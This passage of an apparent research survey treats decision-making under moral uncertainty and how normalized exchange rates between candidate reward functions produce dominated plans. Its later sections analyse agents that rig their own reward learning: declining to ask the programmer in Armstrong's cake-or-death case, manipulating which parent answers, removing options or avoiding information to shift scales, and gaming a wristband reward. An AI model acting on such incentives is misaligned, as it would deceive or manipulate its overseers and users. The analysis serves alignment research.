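With pain as the common unit, the two are almost equal. The agent could now learn from evidence about how much pain people would accept in order to flourish, because that evidence is relevant to the 1,000.

If two theories share more than one good, however, we again have to choose a unit. Tomasik describes Jim, who has a happy childhood and dies of cancer at 23 after months of severe pain. A traditional utilitarian puts his happiness at +10 and his suffering at −1. A negative utilitarian thinks there was ten times as much suffering as happiness. If the two agree about happiness, the second view's numbers are +10 and −100, and Jim's life has an expected value of −40.5 when each view is equally likely to be right. If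 they agree about suffering, the numbers are +0.1 and −1, and the expected value is +4.05. No medical fact about Jim would settle which numbers to use. An explanation of why one view is mistaken might settle it, as in Riedener's example of kindness and promises. One such explanation would be that the traditional view underrates extreme pain because its defenders have never felt any.

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025), Makins bases the common scale on the agent's desires rather than on the theories. He would ask how much the agent desires an option, supposing a theory is true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. He argues that this deals with both the comparison problem and swamping. It also gives the agent something to learn, since people can be unsure how strongly they would want something. But a desire can change without any new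 evidence about morality. If the scale followed each such change, the agent would be back to recalculating it, because of changes in its moods rather than in its options.

Other writers look for procedures that work without a complete common scale. Tomasik prefers the imagined parliament that Baker also suggested. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a bargaining method that respects the common intuition that a donor torn between theories should divide a fortune among them in proportion to their credence in each. Ecoffet and Lehman, following MacAskill, suggest first merging all the theories that can be compared into a "virtual" theory by taking expectations, and using another method only for what is left.

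That division suits learned scales. Within a group of comparable candidates, the agent can update its credences in the pairs and let the effective rates change. It can't learn the scale between groups from evidence, so if it still wants to add the groups together, it must choose a rate by convention and then decide whether to keep or recalculate it.

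## Whether recalculated scales produce plans that every candidate rejects

Replacing an exchange rate whenever the options change can do harm even if the rate is only a convention and no rate is correct. Gustafsson describes decision trees in which an agent that recalculates its scales follows a plan that is worse, in expectation, than another plan it could have followed, and worse on every candidate to which it gives any credence.

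### Case Two

He begins with a single choice, Case One. Going up is worth 5 on theory $T_1$ and 1 on theory $T_2$, going down is worth 4 on both, and the agent has slightly more credence in $T_1$. Many people think the agent should go down, because going up gains only one unit if $T_1$ is correct and loses three if $T_2$ is. But this argument compares units across theories, so anyone who finds such comparisons arbitrary can reject it.

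In Case Two the agent starts with credence 1/2 in each theory. It knows that someone has just published a strong new argument for one of them, but not for which. The news will raise its credence in the favoured theory to 1/2 + ε, where ε is less than 1/4, and the choice it then faces also depends on the news. With ε = 0.1, the tree looks like this:

| | If the news favours $T_1$ | If the news favours $T_2$ |
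|---|---|---|
| Credences in $T_1$ and $T_2$ | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Up | 5 on $T_1$, 1 on $T_2$ | 1 on $T_1$, 5 on $T_2$ |
| Down | 4 on both | 4 on both |

Suppose the agent computes min-max scales over the two available options. On each theory, the better option then scores 1 and the worse one 0. Up gets 0.6 and down gets 0.4 whatever the news is, so the agent always goes up.

The plan's value if $T_1$ is correct depends on how probable news for $T_1$ is when $T_1$ is correct. The agent gives such news a probability of 1/2 and would respond to it with credence 0.6 in $T_1$, so the probability that $T_1$ is correct and the news favours it is 0.3. Dividing by the initial credence of 1/2 gives a probability of 0.6 for such news if $T_1$ is correct. An argument that ought to raise confidence in $T_1$ has to be more likely to turn up if $T_1$ is correct. Always going up is therefore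 worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on $T_1$, or 3 + 4ε in general. The tree is symmetrical, so the figure for $T_2$ is the same.

| Plan | Expected value on $T_1$ | Expected value on $T_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Up whatever the news | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Up only if the news favours $T_1$ | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Up only if the news favours $T_2$ | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Down whatever the news | 4 | 4 |

The agent doesn't know which column is right, but it knows that the first row is worse than the last in both. Following the first plan therefore violates plan dominance, which forbids following a plan when another available plan has a higher expected value under every candidate with positive credence. This test compares values only within each column, so if $T_2$'s values were a thousand times larger, its column would show 3,400 and 4,000, and the result would be the same.

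The loss is 1 − 4ε on each theory, so it is largest when the news is weak. With ε = 0.3, always going up would be worth 4.2, more than always going down. Recalculation causes this loss by making the agent reverse its priorities on slight evidence.

### Why a constant rate avoids the loss

Let $r$ be the number of $T_2$ units that one $T_1$ unit is worth. After news for $T_1$, going up gains one unit of $T_1$ at credence 0.6 and loses three units of $T_2$ at credence 0.4, so it is worthwhile only if $r$ is above 2. After news for $T_2$ it is worthwhile only if $r$ is below 1/2. No single number meets both conditions. In units of $T_2$, the expected values are:

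| Exchange rate $r$ | After news for $T_1$ | After news for $T_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | Down (4.0 against 3.4) | Down (4.0 against 3.4) |
| 10 throughout | Up (30.4 against 25.6) | Down (18.4 against 7.0) |
| Recalculated: 3, or 1/3 | Up (9.4 against 8.8) | Up (3.1 against 2.9) |

The recalculating agent values a unit of $T_1$ nine times as highly after one piece of news as after the other, although the odds on $T_1$ differ only by a factor of 2.25. The agent with a constant rate of ten to one may be badly mistaken about how the theories compare. But it accepts a plan worth only 2.8 on $T_2$ in exchange for 4.6 on $T_1$, whereas the recalculating agent gives up value on both theories.

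The same holds for every positive rate. With a constant rate, the agent maximizes a weighted sum of the two columns, and no positive weights give 3.4 and 3.4 a higher sum than 4 and 4. For other values of ε, always going up is optimal under some constant rate only if ε is above 1/4, the same threshold at which that plan stops being dominated.

Learned scales also pass the test, provided it counts each pairing of a theory with a scale as a separate candidate, as Gustafsson does when he treats amplified variants as different theories. Suppose each theory's scale is equally likely to be 10 or 0.1. If a theory is correct, the news favours it with probability 0.9 when its scale is 10 and 0.3 when its scale is 0.1. These average to 0.6, so always going up is still worth 3.4 against 4 on each theory, and the plan would fail a test that counted only theories. An agent that learns its scales will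 always go up because this is worth 4.6 against 4 on the large-scale version of each theory, where a lot is at stake, and 2.2 against 4 on the small-scale version, where very little is.

### The rules that fail

Min-max normalization is one of five rules that Gustafsson shows to go wrong in Case Two. After news for $T_1$, with ε = 0.1, they compare the options as follows:

| Rule | What it compares | Up | Down |
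|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Value on the likeliest theory | 5 | 4 |
| My Favourite Option | Probability of being the right option | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Borda | Options beaten minus options that beat it, weighted by credence | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Min-max normalization | Expected normalized value | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Variance normalization | Expected z-score | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The last three rules fail when they range only over the options available at the time.

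An earlier version of the complaint needs neither news nor chance. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objected that Lockhart's rule, which is min-max normalization in each decision, can lead to courses of action that other courses dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* traces this to the rule's looking at each choice in isolation, so that it trades the same two theories off differently on different occasions. For example, suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in each theory, chooses once on Monday and once on Tuesday, and adds up the values:

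| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 on $T_1$, 1 on $T_2$ | 1 on $T_1$, 5 on $T_2$ |
| Down | 4 on both | 4 on both |
| Third option | 4 on $T_1$, 0 on $T_2$ | 0 on $T_1$, 4 on $T_2$ |

On Monday the spreads are 1 and 4, so a unit of $T_1$ is worth four units of $T_2$. Going up gains one unit of $T_1$ and loses three of $T_2$, so the agent goes up. On Tuesday the rate is reversed, and the agent goes up again. It ends the two days with 6 on each theory, when it could have had 8. The loss is certain, not just expected, and mean-max and variance normalization lead to the same choices. The agent never takes the third option, but without it up and down would tie on both days.

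Somebody who gave $T_1$ a little more credence and followed it would go up on Monday and down on Tuesday, for 9 on $T_1$ and 5 on $T_2$, which is not a dominated result. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) argued in *In defence of my favourite theory* that following one's favourite theory gives consistent choices over time, while its main rivals either fall to moral analogues of money pumps or need a way to compare theories. But if an agent's favourite theory changes with new evidence, its choices are consistent only between one piece of evidence and the next. Gustafsson gave up the view because of Case Two.

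One remedy is to normalize over all possible options instead of the available ones, so that the scales never change. Gustafsson replies that there seem to be infinitely many possible options. Most Borda scores are then infinity minus infinity, and min-max fails for total utilitarianism, which has no best option because a world with more happiness is always possible. Variance has a similar problem unless the options are weighted, and if the weights depend on the agent's current beliefs about which options it will have, the scales are no longer fixed. A machine with a finite list of policies avoids the infinities, but normalizing once over that list amounts to fixing the scales, as does computing them from the plans available at the first node.

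### When the stakes do not depend on the news

In Case Two, the news that changes the agent's credences also determines which choice it will face. Someone might suspect that this coincidence causes the trouble.

Gustafsson's Case Four separates the two. The agent first learns which theory the new argument favours. A chance event with even odds then determines which of two problems the agent faces. In one problem, going up is worth 7 on $T_1$ and 1 on $T_2$, and in the other these values are reversed. Going down is worth 6 on both theories in both problems. Under all five rules, the agent should go up if the favoured theory gives that option a 7, and go down otherwise.

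If $T_1$ is correct, the news favours it with probability 1/2 + ε, and the agent then gets 7 or 6 with equal chances. Otherwise it gets 6 or 1. The plan is worth

$$\left(\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)\frac{7+6}{2}+\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)\frac{6+1}{2}=5+3\varepsilon$$

on $T_1$, and the same on $T_2$. Always going down is worth 6, so the rules' plan is dominated whenever ε is below 1/3. With ε = 0.1 it gets 5.3. The agent is prepared to give up five units of $T_2$ for one of $T_1$ in the first problem and five units of $T_1$ for one of $T_2$ in the second, with a slight shift in credence deciding which of these bad bargains it will accept.

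### Conditional expectations and imaging

The figure of 3.4 in Case Two relies on the claim that news for $T_1$ is more probable if $T_1$ is correct. Some readers may object that the truth of a moral theory doesn't cause anything to appear in a journal, so perhaps the agent should suppose $T_1$ correct and leave the probability of the news at 1/2. The philosopher David Lewis described a method of supposition called imaging that has this effect. To image on a claim, the agent moves its credence in each possible world where the claim is false to the most similar world where the claim is true.

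Imaging doesn't help the recalculating agent in Case Two. With even chances of each piece of news, always going up is worth (5 + 1)/2 = 3 on each theory and always going down is still worth 4, so the loss gets bigger. Imaging also makes no difference to the Monday and Tuesday choices, which involve no news. The objection matters because plan dominance might be the wrong principle if it uses the wrong probabilities.

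Gustafsson answers with Case Three, in which he grants that the two theories share a genuine scale. News again favours one theory or the other with equal probability, and this time it raises the agent's credence in the favoured theory to 3/4. Going up is worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other. Going down is worth 2 on the favoured theory and 6 on the other. An agent that maximizes expected value goes up, since ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 1 = 4 and ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3. Conditional on either theory, the expected values are also 4 for going up and 3 for going down. Imaging reverses this ranking, because at even chances going up is worth 3 and going down is worth 4. A dominance principle based on imaging would therefore forbid the choice that maximizes expected value, even when everyone knows exactly how the theories compare.

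That answer shows only that imaging and expected value conflict, and a committed defender of imaging could give up expected value. A case from Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* is harder to dismiss. An angel that knows what is good and never lies leaves Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She can tell from the squeal inside that it holds one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. On Theory A, releasing an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On Theory B, the values are reversed. She is evenly split between the theories, and therefore between the creatures.

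If Heloise evaluates the angel's box on Theory A using her overall credence of 1/2 in each creature, opening it scores ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −0.5. It scores the same on Theory B, so by this method she should leave the box shut, even though she is certain that opening it would be good. A box from an equally honest devil, who promises something very bad, also scores −0.5, because her credences in the theories and the creatures are the same. The boxes differ in how the creature inside depends on which theory is correct. If Theory A is correct, the angel's box must contain an azzip and is worth 1, while the devil's must contain a buzzip and is worth −2. Podgorski concludes that an agent should evaluate options on each theory using its credences conditional on that theory, and he restates the dominance principle accordingly. If Heloise left the probabilities unchanged, as imaging does in Gustafsson's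 trees, she would turn the angel away.

Podgorski also argues that it isn't strange for factual beliefs to depend on moral ones. If a wise friend spends her Saturdays on whatever cause is worthiest, your view of which cause that is should affect where you expect to find her. Such dependence is normal with candidate reward functions. For example, an owner's note about dinner is evidence about the robot's job only because the note is more likely if the job is cooking.

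### Could a rule without comparisons do better?

Gustafsson thinks the five rules fail for a common reason. In Case One, a rule that makes no comparisons between theories can use only the facts that there are two options, that two theories disagree about them, and that one theory has slightly more credence. It can't use the size of each theory's gap between the options, because rescaling a theory can make its gap as large or small as we like. He finds it hard to see what a conscientious person could do with so little information except follow the likelier theory and go up. By separability, the agent must then also go up after news for $T_1$ in Case Two, since the choice there is the same and the other branch is out of reach. By symmetry, it must go up after news for $T_2$ as well, and so it follows the dominated plan.

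The weak point in this argument is "hard to see", since a rule might choose at random or even follow the less likely theory. Neither kind of rule avoids plans that every theory rejects, provided it treats the theories alike. Let $q$ be the probability that the rule follows the likelier theory when the credences are 0.6 and 0.4. In Case Two the agent then goes up with probability $q$ after either piece of news, and its plan is worth 4 − 0.6$q$ on each theory, which is below 4 unless $q$ is zero. If $q$ is zero, the agent always follows the less likely theory. Suppose we then swap the payoffs of going up between the two branches, so that going up is worth 5 on the less likely theory. The agent now always goes up, and its plan is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 on each theory. A rule can avoid this result by favouring one theory whatever the evidence, but that is hardly an improvement.

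The bargaining method of Kaczmarek and colleagues is a good test because it is designed to avoid comparisons. In a choice between separate options, an imagined representative of each theory holds a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the agent's credence in that theory. The winner decides, but the representatives may make deals beforehand. When the only options are up and down and the theories disagree, the representatives have no deal to make. The agent then goes up with probability 0.6, and its plan in Case Two is worth 3.64 on each theory. In a second version, the agent skips the lottery and takes the option most likely to win, which returns the plan's value to 3.4.

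The representatives do better if they bargain before the news. Without a deal, each would have an even chance of imposing its favourite plan, which gives 4.6 to its own theory and 2.8 to the other, so each theory would get 3.7 on average. Both gain by agreeing that the agent will go down whatever happens, and this agreement requires no exchange rate between the theories. But once the news favours $T_1$, its representative would gain by reopening the deal, and new bargaining over the two remaining options would send the agent up again with probability 0.6. The method avoids the dominated plan only if the agent honours the earlier agreement, which violates separability.

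Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a related difficulty that Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to work on reducing extinction risk. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory that mildly favours killing the one and strongly favours the work on extinction risk, and a common-sense theory that mildly favours the homeless and strongly opposes the killing. If she treats the choices separately, each is a coin toss. If she treats them as one choice, the theories' representatives trade, and each gets the outcome it prefers where its theory has more at stake: she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction risk. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that normalized expected value also has a small-worlds problem.

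They solve this by defining an agent's options as the plans it can decide on at the time. This definition includes both of Jenny's choices without requiring her to plan the rest of her life. It would also include all four plans in Case Two, as long as the agent decides before the news arrives.

No published reply seems to address Gustafsson's argument directly. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite his paper only among the critics of comparisons between theories. Côté (2023) raises a different challenge in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, arguing that on very minimal definitions of a moral theory the expected value across theories is undefined, and that every approach to moral uncertainty has pathological results. If so, moral philosophers can't simply fall back on a constant exchange rate. This is less of a problem for an agent with a short list of numerical reward functions,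 since the weighted sum exists whenever each candidate's expected reward is finite.

### An agent that never chose a plan

In Case Two the agent makes its only choice after the news. Going up is not dominated at that point, because it is the better option on the theory the agent now finds more likely. A defender of recalculation could say that nobody chose the plan of always going up, so nobody can be blamed for it.

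Gustafsson's principle concerns the plans an agent follows, whether or not it ever chose them. By his definition, an agent follows a plan if it would act in accordance with it at every choice point it might reach. Case Two lacks a first choice, so he suggests adding one between its tree and an identical tree. The plans that involve going up are then dominated at a point where the agent has a choice. But choosing between identical trees cannot improve the agent's prospects, so a critic may still feel that no one has done anything wrong.

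The fault is plainer if the agent can choose, before the news, either to lock itself into going down or to leave its later choice open. If it can predict its own behaviour, it knows that locking in is worth 4 on each theory and staying free is worth 3.4. Under all five rules, the agent locks in, because both theories rank that option first. By the same reasoning, an agent that recalculates its scales would give up as much as 0.6 units on each theory's own scale to keep the recalculation from changing its choice.

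There may be no lock. A machine built to recalculate at every step may be unable to carry out a plan of going down, and Gustafsson counts a plan as available only if the agent can follow it intentionally. Plan dominance then doesn't apply to the machine, nor does it apply to an agent switched on after the news arrives. It does apply to the designer, who chooses the rule before the news arrives and can choose either kind. Suppose a thousand such machines each face Case Two independently, and $T_1$ is the correct theory for all of them. About 600 will receive news that favours $T_1$ and score 5, and the other 400 will score 1, for an average of about 3.4. With a constant rate of one to one, every machine would have scored 4.

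## Whether the agent gains by influencing its own scales

In Case Two the agent could not influence the news it received or the options it then faced, but many agents can influence both. A household robot can decide what to ask its owner, and it can throw away the ingredients for a dinner it doesn't want to cook. If it also recalculates its scales, such actions change how it will weigh the candidates later, and it may have reason to take them for that effect alone. Researchers first studied such incentives in agents that learn which reward function is correct. Their results concern credences, but most carry over to scales.

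### Cake or death

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) describes an agent with credence 1/2 that baking cakes is good and 1/2 that killing people is good. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death earns one point under the candidate reward function that favours it. Before acting, the agent can ask its programmer which candidate is correct. There is no penalty for asking, and the answer removes the agent's uncertainty.

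If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at ½ × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will bake a cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. Under its current credences, the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths 1.5, for an average of 1. An agent that values outcomes by its current credences will therefore choose not to ask.

The agent's mistake is to judge later acts by credences it will no longer hold. The cake is worth a full point if the programmer says "cake", and the deaths are worth three if the programmer says "death". *Cake, or death!*, a blog post, uses these values to calculate that asking has an expected value of 2, so an agent that reasons this way asks.

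That repair still fails if the agent works out that the programmer would say "cake" but changes its credences only when it hears the answer. Asking is now worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask and causes three deaths. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would sacrifice something for the chance to ask. To prevent this, Armstrong requires that no action change the expected credence in any candidate. He calls this conservation of expected ethics, by analogy with the rule that a Bayesian cannot expect evidence to push a belief in a particular direction. An agent that meets the condition and foresees the answer "cake" already believes that it should value cakes.

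Armstrong shows that even this is not enough, using a case close to the problem of scales. The agent knows that it can make either three of one thing or one of the other, but not which thing is easier to make. It will find out before it acts, so it plans to make three of the easy thing, for an expected value of 1.5. Then a reliable source offers to tell it that the right goal is the hard one. The statement is symmetric between cake and death, so the credences stay at 1/2. But after hearing it, the agent would make only one of whatever is correct, for a value of 1, so it would rather not hear it. The statement connects which candidate is correct with how much the agent can achieve by that candidate's measure, which is close to what a spread measures.

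Armstrong therefore requires expected credences to stay the same conditional on any fact, not just overall. He admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets this requirement. One idea is to adjust the agent's initial probabilities until it does, but he doubts that this works in general and suspects that extreme values could distort the adjustment.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

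Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, developed these conditions into a general theory. In their main example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine. The banking reward pays 10 and the medical one pays 1. The child asks one parent which career is right and treats the answer as final. Whether this counts as learning depends on what the child expects the parents to say:

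| What the child expects | What the choice of parent does | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on banking or medicine with equal probability | Nothing, since both would reveal the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent independently says either, with equal probability | Decides the career if they disagree, but leaves the odds even | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banking and the father says medicine | Decides the career | Riggable |

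A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can shift its expected result. Let $e(h)$ be the mixture of candidate reward functions after history $h$, each weighted by its credence. The process is unriggable if, for every action $a$,

$$\sum_o P(o \mid h, a)\, e(hao) = e(h),$$

where $o$ ranges over the observations that might follow. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale: its expected next value always equals its present value. Uninfluenceable learning is stricter. The correct reward function must depend only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions do not set, so that the agent can discover the answer but cannot make it true.

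An unriggable process can still be open to manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss, and will earn a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch so that it will be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance that the reward will be for a white win is 1/2 either way, so the martingale condition holds. But the program gains by flipping the switch, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

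An agent with a riggable learning process can choose an action that is worse on every candidate reward function. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banking and the father medicine, and that asking the mother lowers the reward by one point on both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 for banking is more than 1 for medicine. Yet asking the father would have been better on both, with 10 instead of 9 for banking and 1 instead of 0 for medicine. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a certain sacrifice on every candidate, and that an agent with a riggable process would make one after some relabelling of its reward functions. Giving the candidates new scales is one kind of relabelling, so a convenient choice of scales can prevent the sacrifice while leaving the process riggable.

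They tested the theory in a small grid world. The money is one step north of the agent and is worth 10 if banking is correct. A stethoscope is one step south and is worth 1 if medicine is correct. The father stands one step west and the mother two steps east, and each turn costs 0.1. The standard agent believes whichever parent it asks first. A counterfactual agent pursues whatever the mother would say, and the experimenters counted her answer as the correct one. Both agents learned by trial and error, over a thousand runs:

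| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banking, father medicine | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both medicine | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

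In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but takes four extra turns to get her to say it. In the second row, it avoids both parents because, by staying ignorant, it keeps half its credence in the more lucrative career.

### Judging plans by present or later weights

An agent that can change its credences needs a rule for which credences to use when it compares plans. Armstrong worked through several such rules using a version of his cooking and washing robot that sets its own job by pulling levers. The pizzas are one step north of the robot, the mud splatter one step south, the washing lever one step west and the cooking lever two steps east. Until it pulls a lever, the robot gives each job a credence of 1/2.

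| Credences the robot uses to weigh rewards | What happens |
|---|---|
| Those it will hold at the end, for all rewards | It cooks, then walks to the cooking lever |
| Those it will hold at the end, for future rewards only | It plans to do the same, but goes off to wash after cooking |
| Those it holds now | It disagrees with its later self about what to do |
| Those it will hold when each reward arrives | It pulls each lever just before doing the matching job |

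Under the first rule, cooking and then pulling the lever is worth 0.8, while cooking and stopping is worth only 0.45 because the pizzas then count for half. The robot therefore chooses to pull the lever, although walking to it achieves nothing. If it had stopped after cooking, it would have earned 0.95 instead of 0.8 by the cooking reward, and lost 0.05 instead of 0.2 by the washing reward. *Reward function learning*, the sequel to the post that introduced this robot, notes that the chosen plan is worse by both candidate reward functions.

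A robot that ignores past rewards has no reason to use the lever once it has cooked, since "learning" that cooking was right would only raise the value of something already done. If the levers are inside the rooms where it cooks and washes, a robot that judges by its present credences plans to do both jobs, for a value of 0.6. After cooking, however, it believes that only cooking is right and stops, which is worth only 0.45 by its original credences. Weighing each reward by the credences held at the time avoids such conflicts between the robot's plan and its later choices, but the robot then spends nine turns going back and forth between levers and jobs, for a total of 1.05.

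Most of these differences disappear when the robot can discover its job but not set it. *Reward function learning* proves that when the learning process is unriggable in this way, weighing rewards by the final credences leads to the same choices as weighing each reward by the credences held when it arrives, and that past rewards no longer matter.

The same alternatives exist for an agent that recalculates its scales. If it judges the future by today's scales, it has reason to restrain its later self. At noon, the household robot with four plans values plan B at 13.67 cleaning points and plan C at 13.33, but it will switch to C in the evening if plan D, the messy dinner, has dropped out. It would therefore sacrifice up to a third of a point of expected value to prevent the switch. It could do this by keeping the ingredients for the messy dinner on the counter until evening, so that D stays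 in the comparison set even though the robot will never cook it.

Such a robot can also have reason to avoid information. Suppose it counts D as available until it learns otherwise, and it can check for free. If it finds that D is impossible, it will recalculate and choose C, which is worse by its current scales. If it finds that D is possible, nothing changes. By its current scales, then, it does better not to check, much as agents with ambiguous probabilities sometimes decline free information.

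### Removing options to raise the score

An agent that judges plans by the scales it will hold at the end does not disagree with its later self, but it has a motive to change those scales. There seems to be no published example of this, but one is easy to construct.

Suppose an agent has four options and gives equal credence to two candidate reward functions. It uses min-max scores from 0 to 1. Before choosing, it can remove options A and C, but doing so lowers its reward by one point under both candidates, whatever it does next.

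| Option | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | Score | $R_1$ and $R_2$ after the removal | Score after the removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 0 | 0.5 | | |
| B | 6 and 6 | 0.6 | 5 and 5 | 1 |
| C | 0 and 10 | 0.5 | | |
| D | 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 and −1 | 0 |

The agent will choose B in either case. If it removes A and C first, B's value falls from 6 to 5 under both candidate reward functions. This would lower B's score from 0.6 to 0.5 on the original scales, but raises it to 1 on the revised ones. An agent that uses the revised scales therefore removes A and C, which makes the outcome worse by every measure it thinks might be correct and so violates plan dominance.

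The size of the loss from the removal doesn't matter, because it lowers B and D equally. B still scores 1 even if the loss is a hundred points. An added constant is harmless when an agent compares options on one set of scales, but this agent compares futures in which the constants differ. Leaving the constants out limits the loss the agent will accept but doesn't eliminate the incentive. If the agent only divides by the spread, B scores 5/6 (about 0.83) after the removal, and the agent would accept a loss of up to 2.4 points on each candidate. Mean-max and variance normalization create the same incentive, since the removal raises B's score from 1 to 1.67 under mean-max and from 1.41 to 1.67 under variance normalization.

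The score rises because the candidates disagreed about A and C, and once those options are gone, both rank B first. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) warns of a similar effect in groups of people, whom an AI system could have an incentive to manipulate into agreement because less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy.

A rule about credences cannot prevent the removal, since the agent's credences stay at 1/2 throughout. The removal does violate the martingale condition if we apply the condition to the whole weighted sum, including the scales, because the agent's action changes the expected result. An agent has an incentive to influence its scales only if it can predict its later scales and ranks plans by them. Running normalization during training does not by itself produce such an agent.

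### Finding out what is at stake

A Bayesian agent can expect evidence to raise a candidate's scale, even though it cannot expect evidence to raise its credence in that candidate. Suppose the spread of $R_1$ is equally likely to be 5 or 15. The average spread is 10, which gives a scale of 0.1. If the agent learns the spread, the scale becomes either 1/5 or 1/15, which averages to about 0.133. The expected weight of $R_1$ rises by a third, although learning the spread gives the agent no reason to think $R_1$ is more likely to be correct. This is the arithmetic behind the two-envelopes problem, not a finding from the work on reward learning.

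The effect can give an agent a reason to pay for useless information. Suppose it has even credences and these three plans:

| Plan | $R_1$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Serve $R_1$ | 4 | 0 |
| Serve $R_2$ | 0 | 5 |
| Cause a disaster | −1 or −11, equally likely | −5 |

The disaster sets the bottom of both scales, even though the agent will never cause it. Before the agent investigates, its expected score on $R_1$ is −6, so both spreads are 10. Serving $R_1$ is worth ½ × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 and serving $R_2$ is worth 0.25, so the agent serves $R_2$.

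Now let the agent find out how bad the disaster would be. If the answer is −1, the spread of $R_1$ is 5, serving $R_1$ is worth 0.4 and the agent does that. If the answer is −11, serving $R_1$ is worth 0.13 and the agent serves $R_2$ as before. The average value is 0.325, so an agent that judges by its later scales would give up as much as 1.5 points of $R_2$ to find out. Even a firm commitment to serve $R_1$ would rise in value from 0.2 to 0.267, with exactly the same results in the world. (Setting each candidate's worst plan at zero makes the gain from investigating much smaller but does not remove it.)

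Information can also lower a candidate's scale. In Tarsney's example, learning the state of the world cuts one theory's scale to a fifth. An agent that can choose which facts to investigate can therefore favour either candidate, even if it updates its credences perfectly.

### Putting the scales out of reach

The simplest remedy is to set the scales before the agent acts. In the example with four options, the plans available at the start include removing A and C and then choosing B or D. Over all the plans, each candidate's scores run from −1 to 10. Choosing B directly scores 7/11, or about 0.64, and removing A and C first scores 6/11, or about 0.55, so the agent does not remove any options.

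Whoever draws up the comparison set can still influence the result. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory* warns that one could rig the outcome by including impossible events that are wonderful or terrible under one theory and nearly neutral under another. These events would widen the first theory's spread and so reduce its weight. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalization that avoids both dominated choices and a single dictatorial theory is immune to lying about scores. Suppose the household robot gets its cleaning scores from someone who cares only about cleaning. That person could claim that the messy dinner scores 10 instead of 0. This would halve the cleaning spread, just as losing plan D does, and the robot would clean the whole flat.

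An agent can learn a scale without being able to influence it, if the scale depends on facts that the agent discovers but does not set. In the disaster example, the scale of $R_1$ could depend on a fact about the disaster that makes it 1/5 in one possible world and 1/15 in the other. The agent would use the average of 0.133 until it knows which world it is in. Investigating would then no longer raise the expected scale, and the agent would serve $R_1$ without investigating. The scale could also be based on a good that both candidates value equally, or on the owner's willingness to pay.

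But an agent can usually influence facts about what people want. If the robot asks how much dinner matters just after its owner has missed lunch, the owner will probably give a higher figure. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. In the comments on *Reward function learning*, its author adds that people who are asked about their preferences partly report them, partly discover them and partly form new ones, and that these three processes can't be cleanly separated. He would accept a little rigging in exchange for other advantages.

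A scale that the agent can't influence can still be a bad one. In one of the post's examples, a robot can ask either an adult or an infant what its job is, and the infant answers at random. "Do what the infant says" and "do the opposite of what the adult wants" are both uninfluenceable. An exchange rate chosen by a coin toss yesterday would be uninfluenceable too.

Counterfactual learning lets an agent use feedback that it could otherwise manipulate. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot change that reward. An agent told to maximize the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. The third instruction, the counterfactual one, is to maximize the reward that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put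 a message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that message about what would otherwise have been there.

A designer could define scales in the same way, using the options that would have remained if the agent had followed some default policy. If the default is to leave all four options in place, removing A and C has no effect on the spread. However, the designer has to choose the default, and that choice can determine what the agent does. If the household robot's default is to wait until evening, when plan D will have dropped out, the robot uses the evening rate from noon onwards and plans to clean the whole flat. If the default keeps all the noon plans open, the robot plans the smaller dinner.

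*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) shows another problem. A robot is meant to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later sell drinks to anyone who wears one. Half the guests are adults, and two thirds of guests look their age. The robot loses a point for each guest it asks for identification. Staff check one guest in a hundred, and it also loses a point if they find a mistake. It gains a point for serving a drink to a guest with a wristband and loses one for serving a guest without. The robot earns about 0.50 per guest if it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, but 0.99 if it gives them to everyone.

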